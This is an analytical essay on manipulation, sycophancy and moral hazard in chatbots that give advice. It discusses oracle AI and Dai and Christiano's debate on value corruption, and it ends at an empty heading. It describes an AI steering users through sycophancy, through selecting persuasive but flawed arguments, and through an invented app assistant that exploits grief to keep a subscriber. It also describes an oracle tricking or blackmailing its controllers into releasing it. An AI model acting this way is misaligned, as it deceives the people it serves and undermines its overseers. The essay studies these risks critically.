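# Manipulation and moral hazard in AI systems that people consult

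## The problem and its terms

People ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems about their health, money, work and relationships, and many act on the answers. This creates two dangers. One is manipulation, in which the system changes what people believe or want by illegitimate means. The other is moral hazard, in which those who control or use the system give in to a temptation to do harm they would otherwise have avoided. Writers on AI safety discussed both dangers when conversational AI was still hypothetical. The dangers are now practical concerns because chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT offer advice on demand to a large part of the world's population.

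Suppose a woman with a job offer in another city tells a chatbot about the offer, her salary, her mortgage and her doubts, and asks whether she should accept it and sell her house. A close friend has told her not to go, so she asks about the friend as well. The chatbot recommends the move and suggests that the friend is holding her back. She resigns, sells the house and stops returning the friend's calls. The advice may have been good, but if it was bad, the harm is serious and hard to undo, even though the chatbot only produced text.

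There is some evidence that people behave like this. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each participant had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported that they had followed the advice. For very severe problems, the figure was 62%.

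These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice, after a chat about hobbies. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore a better measure of what the advice sessions added. The researchers also filtered out harmful messages before anyone saw them, so the trial doesn't show what people do with bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. People can evidently resist advice when they can see that it is weak, but manipulative advice would presumably come with better reasons.

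The number of people exposed is very large. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). This figure comes from OpenAI and includes people who only want help with code or an email. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data which suggest that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. If that share still holds and applies to ChatGPT, at most about 240 million of its weekly users do so. Users' questions have also expanded into finance and health over the past year, according to an OpenAI product lead quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

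### Three routes to harm

The woman's story could go wrong in three different ways, and each has a different culprit.

The system itself may steer the user, even if nobody at the company intended it. Suppose a chatbot's training favoured answers that users like, and a user asks it about a job that would require her to move. She sounds excited, so the chatbot matches her excitement. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy, and it is common. *Tailored to you* describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who compared advice from several AI models with advice from ordinary people and found the models more sycophantic. In follow-up experiments, sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships with others.

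Alternatively, the operator may use the system to steer the user. An operator is whoever trains, instructs or deploys an AI, or decides who may use it. A property firm that earns commission on each sale can instruct the chatbot on its website to dwell on falling prices whenever a homeowner hesitates. The woman never sees the instruction, and the AI works as its operator intended. She might receive the same words from a sycophantic chatbot, so the answer's text often doesn't reveal who or what is responsible for it.

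Finally, the user may use the system to manipulate third parties. The woman might ask for a description of her house that keeps buyers from asking about the damp in the cellar, or for a message that will make her friend feel too guilty to object. She gets what she asked for and rates the answer highly. The people harmed take no part in the conversation, so a company that judges its product by how satisfied its users are will record a success.

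All three cases involve persuasion, which is any deliberate attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication, whether fair or unfair. Sycophancy fits only loosely, since it is unclear whether a chatbot does anything deliberately. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. A chatbot that lays out the costs of moving may persuade the woman to stay without manipulating her.

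### The oracle proposal

Long before chatbots were common, some researchers hoped that an AI that only answered questions would be safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such a system an oracle, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the debate. An oracle affects the world only through what people do with its answers. According to Grace's (2014) summary, *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contrasts an oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range goals on its own.

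An oracle is attractive because a person stands between its answer and any effects, and can check the answer, ask someone else or do nothing. An AI with control of machinery or bank accounts can do damage before anyone notices. Bostrom also thought that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from those of its owner. A genie seemed more dangerous to him, because anyone prepared to confine an AI so tightly might as well ask it for blueprints and have people do the construction. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and cautiously concluded that it would probably be safer than an unconfined AI of similar ability.

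One reason for their caution was that an oracle can act through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box that lets out nothing but the answers, and point out that a skilled enough oracle could still trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers into giving it more power. As partial support, they mention informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and often talked another into releasing it. These games were uncontrolled and involved only humans, so they show little more than that a determined person can sometimes succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke also regard news aggregators, which feed readers stories that reinforce their views, as very weak manipulative oracles that already exist.

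Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the idea that an oracle would have no goals. He argued that because any hard question has vastly more wrong answers than right ones, a system that reliably finds the right ones must search for them, deciding which facts to gather and which lines of thought to pursue. In his view, such a system has the goal of finding a correct answer, and more computing power or more control over the world could serve that goal. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he concluded that a powerful system without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". His argument depends on whether this kind of search must involve acting on the world. A pocket calculator finds right answers without trying to influence anyone, and Bostrom counted calculators as narrow oracles. The argument is stronger for a system that plans its own investigations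 than for one that performs a fixed computation.

The LessWrong entry distinguishes a predictor, which estimates what will happen, from an advisor, which recommends what someone should do. Predictions can influence events. If a trusted oracle forecasts a fall in house prices, owners may rush to sell and so cause the fall. Advice raises a further difficulty, because no one can say what a person ought to do without some view of what is good for her. According to the entry, a fully safe advisor would need a complete specification of human values, and anyone who had that specification could build a safe AI of any type. People ask chatbots whether to take a job, sell a house or drop a friend, and these are all questions for an advisor. The safety case for oracles is therefore weakest for the everyday use of chatbots, though these chatbots are far less powerful than the systems Bostrom had in mind.

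Bostrom also described a risk that remains even if an oracle's goals are not faulty. An oracle that answers every question truthfully would give its operator great power, because no one else would have such good advice on markets, weapons and politics. According to Grace's summary, he warned that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended, and that dependence on a single human complicates any ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns by safety. The operator, who decides how to use the answers, was supposed to be the safeguard, but that safeguard fails if the operator has or develops bad intentions.

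Today's products are also moving away from the oracle model. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which Mediasat describes as running all the time and acting without a prompt. They can browse websites, sign in to accounts with the user's permission and make purchases, although the user must confirm each payment. They also scan the user's email and calendar and flag changes the user may have missed. A dot can therefore influence what its user thinks about before the user asks anything.

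### Two senses of moral hazard

"Moral hazard" has an established meaning in economics and a different one in writing on AI, and the two are easy to confuse.

In economics, moral hazard arises when someone takes less care because others bear the cost and cannot see what she does. Insurance is the usual example. Imagine a bicycle worth £1,000 and a good lock that costs £40 a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. An uninsured owner avoids £60 of expected loss for £40, so she buys the lock. Now suppose that an insurer covers half the value. Her own share of the saving drops to £30, and the lock no longer pays. In general, if care costs *c*, lowers the chance of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, and others bear a share *s* of that loss, a self-interested person takes care only when

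*c* < (1 − *s*)(*p* − *q*)*L*.

The insurer could require her to use the lock if it could observe whether she did. It usually cannot, and this hidden action is as much a part of the problem as the shifted cost.

A financial adviser who has an AI draft a client's pension plan has a reason not to check it. Checking would take him an afternoon, while the client bears most of the loss from a mistake and cannot tell whether he checked. The moral hazard of delegation is a person's readiness to take less care, or to behave worse, when an AI does the act and others bear the harm. Blame can strengthen it, because an official who overrides an AI's recommendation will answer for the result personally, whereas one who follows it can blame the AI.

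Yudkowsky used "moral hazard" in a different sense. *Moral hazards in AGI development*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he was a main contributor, concerns the people directing an advanced AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities). The hazard is that they give in to the temptation to use it in ways the rest of us would regard as bad, such as, in the entry's example, declaring themselves "God-Emperors". This is the moral hazard of control. A club treasurer who becomes the only signatory on the club's account faces an everyday version. She may never have thought of paying her own bills with the club's money, but now she needs only her own signature to do it. For a chatbot company, the equivalent might be quietly instructing its chatbot to favour one candidate before an election.

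Unlike the economic problem, the moral hazard of control does not depend on concealment, because a director with enough power has no need to hide. The director may also intend to dominate other people, so the harm is not always a side effect of carelessness. An insurer can restore an owner's caution by leaving her with more of the loss, but it is hard to impose a loss on a director who commands the most powerful system in existence. Appointing overseers is the obvious remedy, but according to the Arbital entry, they face temptations of their own.

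### How the systems learn, and how they fail

The way chatbots are trained explains how an AI can manipulate people without malice. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then usually train it on human feedback. In the standard method, people read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. The developers then repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the second model.

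This process rewards answers that raters approve of. A rater who reads advice about a house sale sees a clear and confident answer, but not the seller's bank balance two years later. If flattery or false confidence raises the score, training will tend to produce more of it, even if no one intended it.

Two kinds of failure matter in this report. Adversarial examples are inputs that reliably trigger errors, often because someone designed them to. A few altered pixels, invisible to a person, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and an odd string of characters can make a chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse. Distributional shift occurs when a system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. A model trained to value houses on ten years of rising prices may do badly in a crash, even without an attacker.

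Both ideas have human counterparts, which some writers call human safety problems. An argument built to exploit a person's blind spots resembles an adversarial example, and people whose judgement formed in ordinary life may reason poorly about choices no one has faced before. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, therefore argues that even a well-meaning AI could corrupt the values of the people who consult it.

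### Kinds of evidence

Philosophers can identify a danger by argument before anyone has built the system that poses it, but argument alone cannot establish how often the danger will occur. Formal models state the assumptions of such an argument exactly, so readers can see which ones the conclusion needs. Researchers who train an AI model that learns to manipulate show that a particular method can produce the behaviour, often in a simplified setting. Randomised experiments with people, such as the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, measure what an AI causes people to do, usually over weeks at most. Records of real conversations are the best evidence of how often these dangers occur, although they seldom show what the user did next. Legal cases and incident reports document what operators and users have done with these systems, and the rules that governments and companies adopt show which conduct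 they have tried to prevent, but neither source covers misuse that nobody noticed.

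## Arguments that a well-meaning AI could still corrupt the people who consult it

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued that an AI could damage people's values even if it was trying to help them. Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its users or operators want, and many treat alignment as the central problem of AI safety. In Dai's view, an aligned AI is only as safe as the people it serves. If their judgement fails in some situation, the AI may lead them into that situation and then pursue whatever they come to want there. The result would be value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would reject if they could reflect on it well.

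### How help could do harm

In Dai's argument, people form their moral instincts in a narrow range of familiar situations. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to do better.

He illustrated this with a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have accidentally evolved. May the player switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, whether she ever means to resume it, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? Most people's firm intuitions about killing come from a world where nobody could save or duplicate the victim. Leaving the game on is not a safe default either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

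A capable and helpful AI would bring people into unfamiliar situations much faster than they would get there alone. It could give a user so much power so quickly that her moral development can't keep up. Someone who has only had to be fair to two children and a few colleagues might find herself deciding how thousands of strangers will live. The AI could also invent entertainment far more addictive than today's video games and social media because users asked for something more fun.

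Persuasive arguments are a subtler case. Suppose a user asks an AI for the best argument it can find about whether she owes her ageing parents anything, and that one bad argument in 1,000 would completely convince her. A friend who makes five bad arguments has about a 0.5% chance of making one of these. An AI that drafts 10,000 bad arguments along with some good ones, and picks whichever she would find most convincing, has about ten of them to choose from. Even if it doesn't intend to mislead her, an AI that judges arguments by how convincing she finds them will select for flaws in her judgement as well as for the arguments' merits. Dai makes the same point about an AI that tries to work out what people most want, since it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values.

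In the last step, Dai suggests that a person's values may give nearly random answers once she is outside the familiar range. An aligned AI that mistakes those answers for her real wishes will pursue them with all its ability, and its behaviour will not look like a malfunction.

Dai accepts that new addictions and disruptive technologies would arrive without AI, but he claims that AI will speed them up more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them. His reason, given in a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence*, is that AI systems can surpass people in fields with plenty of data or feedback, such as games, mathematics and coding, but lag in philosophy, which has much less of either.

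### Corruption on purpose

The other problem Dai raises is that people may deliberately use AI to corrupt each other's values. If many people and organisations have their own AI systems, each has a reason to shift other people's values for its own benefit, even if the others lose more than it gains. For example, a political movement would like more believers, and a company would like customers who care more about what it sells.

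Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because success at manipulation is easy to measure. An attacker can check whether the target expresses the desired belief, or has started to spend money or vote differently, and can train an AI on that result. A defender has no comparable test, because training an AI to block manipulation requires labeled examples, and no one knows how to reliably distinguish manipulation from useful information or honest discussion. For example, a message that changes a person's mind about eating meat might be manipulation or honest discussion. A person could avoid the problem by cutting off all outside contact, including with other people, who might be repeating what an AI told them, but she would also lose most of what helps her values improve.

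That loss is greater for some people than for others. Someone who is certain that nothing matters except the glory of his god can tell his AI to block any message that might change his mind, and in his own view he loses nothing. A person who is unsure what is right needs to hear from people who disagree with her, so she can't block such messages. This kind of contest therefore favours people with simple and certain values over people with complex values and doubts. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list of ways in which AI could go wrong, includes the similar point that AI systems with a definite goal may gain an economic or military advantage partly because they can more easily defend their values against corruption.

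Dai wrote that he himself might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. This makes the incentive more worrying, since it applies to conscientious people as well as cynical ones.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why the corruption of values deserved special attention when rival AI systems could also harm people through arms races and other conflicts. Dai replied that AI systems might settle most conflicts by cooperating, perhaps even by merging into one system in a way each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would reflect the balance of power beforehand, and the contest over values would already have shifted that balance against people with doubts.

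Shah returned to the subject in a 2019 discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a post in which Dai argued that a good future depends on answers to hard philosophical questions. Shah regarded deliberate corruption as a problem of incentives, which policy might solve, and asked whether a technical solution would mean restricting an AI so that it could never corrupt anyone's values. Dai wanted to try both policy and technical solutions. A law against manipulation could reduce the attacker's rewards, but a regulator enforcing it would have the same difficulty as the defender in telling manipulation from honest argument.

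### When asking is itself a risk

A natural safeguard is for an AI to ask when it is unsure. Many safety proposals rely on AI that is corrigible, meaning that it is willing to let the people in charge correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Such an AI would put difficult choices to its user or overseer and wait for an answer.

Dai objects that asking a person what he wants may itself do the damage. Imagine an AI that helps a recently widowed man manage his affairs. It could build a simulation of his wife that talks and jokes as she did, but it does not know whether he would want this. If it describes the simulation to him, he may find the idea impossible to refuse, although it would have horrified him a year earlier or would horrify him a year later. The AI then learns little from his answer about what he valued before it asked. It could avoid influencing him this way by not mentioning the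 simulation, but then it would be making the choice for him.

An AI in a fast-moving world might face many such choices. Dai thought that a cautious AI could become paralysed, or settle for a long series of poor decisions because they seemed safe, while a less cautious one could corrupt its user despite trying hard not to.

Shah answered that the problem doesn't depend on AI, since the same question would presumably corrupt the man if he thought of it himself. He also suggested that people could develop a theory of value corruption with the AI's help, while the AI held back any potentially corrupting questions until the theory was complete. This would work for choices that can wait. But to recognise those questions in the meantime, the AI would already need at least a rough version of the theory. Competitors who did not wait could also gain an advantage.

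### Whether people would notice

Shah thought the comparison between people and machine-learning systems was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly as well as react. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but a person, unlike an image classifier, can stop to think and may realise that her intuitions no longer apply.

Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But the check fails when both err in the same direction, as when someone reasons her way to the conclusion she wanted, or when she is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible cases of people exploiting these weaknesses in others. If human persuaders can sometimes do this, he argued, the check is unlikely to withstand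 an AI that searches much harder for them.

Shah conceded that there are probably arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. He still thought human judgement was less fragile than an image classifier, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far removed from those in which humans evolved, whereas a tiny change to a familiar image can defeat a classifier. This is a good reason, but it is less reassuring about morality, because moral reasoning has no test as clear as whether an engineer's bridge stays up.

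Another commenter distrusted reflection and thought gut feeling was the real safeguard. A grand theory of society may imply that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, and people refuse because of instinct. Dai's game shows the weakness of relying on instinct alone, and he came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other.

People often recognise a mistake only afterwards, and a gambler who knows in the morning that the casino has a hold on him may still lose his house that evening. These cases count against a further objection, which was that people either can never identify the situations in which their values fail, so the problem has no solution, or can identify them and are therefore immune. People need to recognise the failure early enough to act on it, and an AI could help or hinder them.

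### The case for careful overseers

Shah was most optimistic about people who foresee the danger. Many people who work on AI safety already worry about values drifting in bad directions, so he expected some overseers of a powerful AI to share this concern. If they told a corrigible AI about it and were risk-averse enough, the AI would take care not to corrupt them. He had earlier argued that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they did.

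Dai replied that nobody can tell which actions are drastic and irreversible without some view of what matters. Suppose a person thinks it possible that only preventing suffering matters, and fears that future space colonies would contain a great deal of suffering. On that view, spending her money on anything except stopping those colonies might be an irreversible mistake. If she is uncertain enough about her values, almost every action looks drastic on some view she considers possible, so advice to be careful doesn't tell her what to do.

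He also asked whose caution would count. Companies compete for customers, so they have a reason to sell AI that does what each user asks, even users who don't care about caution. Shah hoped that overseers would hold most of the power, and that broader governance would stop users from seriously harming everyone else. Dai pointed out that this would give overseers or their companies tremendous power, which could corrupt them too. Shah agreed that this moral hazard of control was a problem.

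Spreading the power more widely does not obviously help. When someone proposed this in a discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai's list of AI risks he has tried to explain to others, Dai answered that it would make almost every problem on the list worse. He doubted that the average person was more likely than the head of an AI company to worry about the foundations of ethics. His position is consistent, but it leaves little room for an institutional solution, because power may corrupt the few who hold it, and sharing it lets more people use it carelessly or against each other.

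### By what standard could values be wrong?

One commenter raised a more basic question, whether values can be mistaken in the way an image classifier can. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong because there is a fact about which animal is in the picture. But a person judges what is good by her values, so if they rank two bizarre futures arbitrarily, there seems to be nothing for the ranking to contradict. The commenter expected to be indifferent between such futures. If someone later persuaded him to prefer one, he thought his beliefs about the facts would probably have changed, rather than his values.

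Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but appealed to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. Concern for family, learned in childhood, seems less arbitrary than a preference that someone has only because a cosmic ray struck her brain, and an answer that her values produce at random in an alien situation is more like that preference. He also suggested that people value things as they picture them, and that the picture can be wrong. An ineffective charity, for example, may succeed by exploiting the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does.

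Finally, Dai thought philosophical reasoning might show whether there is a right way to extend the more solid parts of a person's values to unfamiliar cases, or whether there are moral facts that settle the matter. Paul Christiano, who was developing methods to make AI do what its users intend, had described the issue as how society's values will change and how people would prefer them to change. Dai objected that this assumes there is no moral truth to get wrong. He said mathematicians want to believe what is true, rather than merely having preferences about how their beliefs will change, and that the same may be true of people's ethical beliefs.

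The argument can be made without assuming that moral facts exist. A man addicted to gambling may wish, in his clearer moments, that he had never developed the taste, and in that sense his values went wrong by his own standard. But this version of the argument requires some way to decide which moments are the clearer ones. If an AI has also shaped how he reflects, his later approval of the change in his values proves very little.

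### Filters for messages

In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano described how people might protect themselves. Before a person saw a message, automated systems would examine it and tell him what effect the sender intended, so that he could decide whether to read it and how to respond. Senders might have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if the message turned out to be harmful, or accept legal liability for the harm. People would also ignore most messages from strangers, as many already do.

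His main reason for optimism is that manipulation and detection require about the same skill, which contradicts Dai's claim that attackers have the advantage. To choose a manipulative message, the attacker's AI must predict that the message will push the recipient towards some conclusion for reasons he would not endorse. An equally capable AI on the recipient's side can make the same prediction and warn him.

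Christiano supported this with a simple model. Let *X* be the judgement that a person would reach after ideal deliberation. Let *I* be what the attacker knows, and assume that her own AI knows it as well. The attacker sends a message *M*, and she reacts with a stated opinion *R*. Her AI then revises its estimate of *X*. If it reasons correctly, the laws of probability require that

E[ E(*X* | *I*, *M*, *R*) | *I* ] = E(*X* | *I*).

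The average of the possible revised estimates equals the original estimate, so the attacker cannot expect to push the AI in any chosen direction.

A woman is deciding whether to accept a job in another city, and her AI thinks there is a 50% chance that she would favour the move after careful reflection. A recruiter sends her a message that would draw a "yes" from 95% of people who would favour the move on reflection, and from 90% of those who would not. If she says yes, the AI should raise its estimate only to about 51%, because nearly everyone says yes to this message. If she says no, the estimate should fall to about 33%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the two estimates still average 50%. The AI discounts her "yes", but the message may still persuade her, so the model protects what the AI does on her behalf more than her own opinions.

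Christiano noted that, in practice, nobody has defined ideal deliberation, a corrigible AI does more than treat its user's opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not. Dai had in mind an attack that exploits these gaps, in which an AI imitates a normal conversation about what is right but chooses each remark to lead the listener towards a fixed conclusion. Each remark would be something a sincere person might say. The error would be philosophical, so the listener's AI could detect it only by knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

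Christiano thought a defender would notice after a few such remarks that they all pushed the same way. But he granted that the defender might be unable to tell whether the attacker had selected them or honest discussion would also lead to the same conclusion, because it never sees the remarks the attacker discarded. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the listener and her AI do not. That often seems to be the case in moral discussion, since people learn from each other's experience.

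Earlier in the exchange, Dai had imagined an automated filter that might model what he would naturally say if no AI had compromised him, and flag anything unusual. If he changed his mind about an ethical question in a way the model had not predicted, and wanted to tell Christiano, his own AI might warn him that the message would raise his risk of being blocked. He might keep quiet, and so might everyone else with a surprising thought. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters could predict than on what people worked out. Such a system would presumably have flagged a critic of slavery in a society that took slavery for granted. The filter's mistakes could also become permanent, because anyone who proposed a better filter might be suspected of trying to weaken the existing one.

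Christiano proposed postponing the difficult moral questions. People could tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, get through the dangerous period, and resume the discussion later. He was unsure whether people would stop arguing in the meantime and whether communities could trust each other again afterwards. The first question worried him more. He thought the problem, like cybersecurity, was not especially hard in principle but possibly too hard for civilisation to cope with.

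More modest filters avoid part of Dai's objection. *Design Sketches*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a tool that highlights sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. A reader could still see the whole message. Checking a citation is much easier than judging a moral argument, so such a tool would work best where Dai's worry is weakest. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) acknowledges a related danger, that methods for improving AI reasoning aids might optimise them for the wrong thing without anyone knowing how to detect the error.

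### How large is the danger?

Christiano did not dispute that some inputs make people behave badly, or that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well, but he doubted that the comparison with machine learning added much, because the available remedies looked so different. Dai replied that the comparison had changed his estimate of the risk. He had assumed that people had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly in the situations all around it. The analogy makes this conceivable, but it cannot show how small the region is.

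In 2018 Christiano guessed that clearly superhuman AI had more than a one-in-three chance of arriving fairly soon, and that alignment failures would then destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future, an expected loss of about 7%. He thought work on how society's values change might be a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai considered the risks from alignment failures and from changes in values comparable, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI did arrive that soon.

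Christiano's reconstruction of the case for worry shows how two people can accept the same argument and still differ tenfold about its importance. The case depends on five claims. Values must be very sensitive to changes in people's environment. AI must speed up harmful changes more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent them, which Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance. That understanding must make a real difference to what people do, it must be inadequate today, and research must be able to improve it. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%. Further argument will not establish how often AI advice shifts people's values, how far, or for how long. Experiments on persuasion can measure some of this over weeks, but the changes that Dai fears could take a generation.

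Dai and Christiano disagreed less about what to do. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working on the motivation of AI and none on value corruption. He argued that even if value corruption were only one-tenth as large a risk, it would justify two researchers. Christiano was happy with about ten researchers on motivation for every one on value corruption.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025) still listed the corrupting effect of power granted by AI, and both intentional and unintentional manipulation of people by AI. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he explained that such problems worry him more than better-known ones because company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while a danger they understand remains unsolved, but may well release one despite a danger they cannot see. He was still discussing the persuasive power of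 AI in 2026, in Forethought's interview *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*. He has never claimed that disaster is certain, and in the 2019 discussion he allowed a significant chance that people would get lucky and the philosophical problems would prove easy enough to solve for the future to go fairly well.

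## What counts as manipulation

Dai argued that nobody can train an AI to block manipulation without a reliable way to label examples of it. Philosophers haven't found one. Most agree that manipulation differs from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option, and from rational persuasion, which gives her reasons and lets her weigh them. But flattery, nagging, guilt trips and graphic warnings about smoking fall between the two, and philosophers disagree about which of these are manipulation and why. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the rival definitions.

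An invented case helps to compare them. A man tells the assistant in a meditation app that he wants to cancel his subscription, which costs £12 a month. The assistant replies that he used the app every night for six weeks after his father died, and that he once wrote that nothing else helped him sleep. Both statements are true. The assistant picked them from dozens of true statements about his account because a model predicted that they would make him saddest about leaving. It doesn't mention that he has not opened the app for four months, and he keeps paying for the subscription.

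### Bypassing or damaging reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason excludes most everyday tactics. The definition best fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone want a Coke. But a mother who tells her son that he would come home for Christmas if he loved her gives him something to think about, and most people would still call it manipulation. The man with the meditation app also thought about what he read, so on a strict version of this definition, the assistant did not manipulate him.

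A looser definition counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation. It covers the guilt trip and the app, but also the smoking warnings and a candidate wearing a smart suit to an interview. The suit is poor evidence of how he will work, yet few people would accuse him of manipulating the employer.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons so that the person responds to them badly. The assistant seems to have this effect, because memories of his father's death drew the man's attention away from the fact that he hadn't used the app for four months. But Noggle points out that there are many kinds of reasons, and the account doesn't settle which ones matter. On financial grounds the man should cancel, but perhaps he shouldn't if he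 keeps the app to honour that period of his life.

### Hidden influence

An influential view is that manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A girl who sees a skin cream advertisement at such a moment has no way to tell that her mood is why she is seeing it.

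The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives an example of manipulation that isn't hidden. A teenager nags his parents for a new phone, and the nagging may wear them down even though they notice it. The example also counts against the view of some philosophers that a manipulator hides his intentions rather than the influence itself, because the parents know what the teenager wants.

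The meditation app fits this account well. The man presumably knows that the company would like him to stay, but not that a model chose those memories to make him sad. Suppose the company added a notice saying, "We picked these messages because they make people sad about leaving." The influence would no longer be hidden, so on this account it would no longer be manipulation, even if just as many customers stayed.

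### Trickery and pressure

Noggle groups together several accounts that treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. On these accounts, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Trickery doesn't require lies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a person who tries to keep someone off a flight by telling him about real plane crashes.

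Emotional blackmail is a difficult case. If a friend threatens to end the friendship unless she gets her way, and means it, her victim may have no false beliefs about his situation, and his fear of losing her is reasonable.

Whether the app's influence counts as trickery depends on what makes a state of mind faulty. The man's grief is appropriate and his memories are accurate, but he may be giving last year's nights too much weight and the past four months too little. Some philosophers ask whether his state of mind is actually faulty, and they could call this trickery. Others, including Noggle in his early work, ask whether the influencer thinks it is faulty. An assistant that only ranks sentences by their predicted effect may have no view on whether his state of mind is faulty.

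Pressure accounts deal better with nagging and blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms. On this view, manipulation lies on a scale between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. But a pure trick, such as drawing someone's attention away from the small print, manipulates without pressure. Most defenders of pressure accounts therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. The assistant applies little pressure, because it makes no threat and the man can still cancel with one tap, but that would change if it asked him to reconsider ten times.

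Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by causing a mistake. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty mental state, while the victim of pressure acts against his better judgement. If the man still thought he should cancel but gave in anyway, he made the second kind of mistake. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any definition will work. He classifies something as manipulation by how closely it resembles clear cases, which have features such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, though no single feature is essential. The app has several of these features, so Cohen could call it fairly manipulative without having to say exactly where manipulation begins.

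### Careless influence

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, accepts that manipulation is sometimes open and looks instead at how the influencer chooses his methods. A manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and doesn't care whether his method shows that person good reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. He compares it to sharing fake news, which people often do to show which group they belong to, without caring much whether the story is true.

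This account gives the clearest verdict against the app. The assistant chose its statements by how sad they would make the man, not by whether they gave him a good reason to stay. The notice on the screen would not change the verdict. The account also implies that a true and relevant statement could be manipulative if the assistant picked it for the wrong reason, which some people will find hard to accept. The candidate in the smart suit is another problem for the account, because he wants to make a good impression and may not care whether the suit gives the employer any reason to hire him.

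A company can't justify every kind of influence by saying that its assistant has to say something when a customer leaves and that anything it says will influence him. Noggle rejects a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. A passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

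### When nobody knows what a system intends

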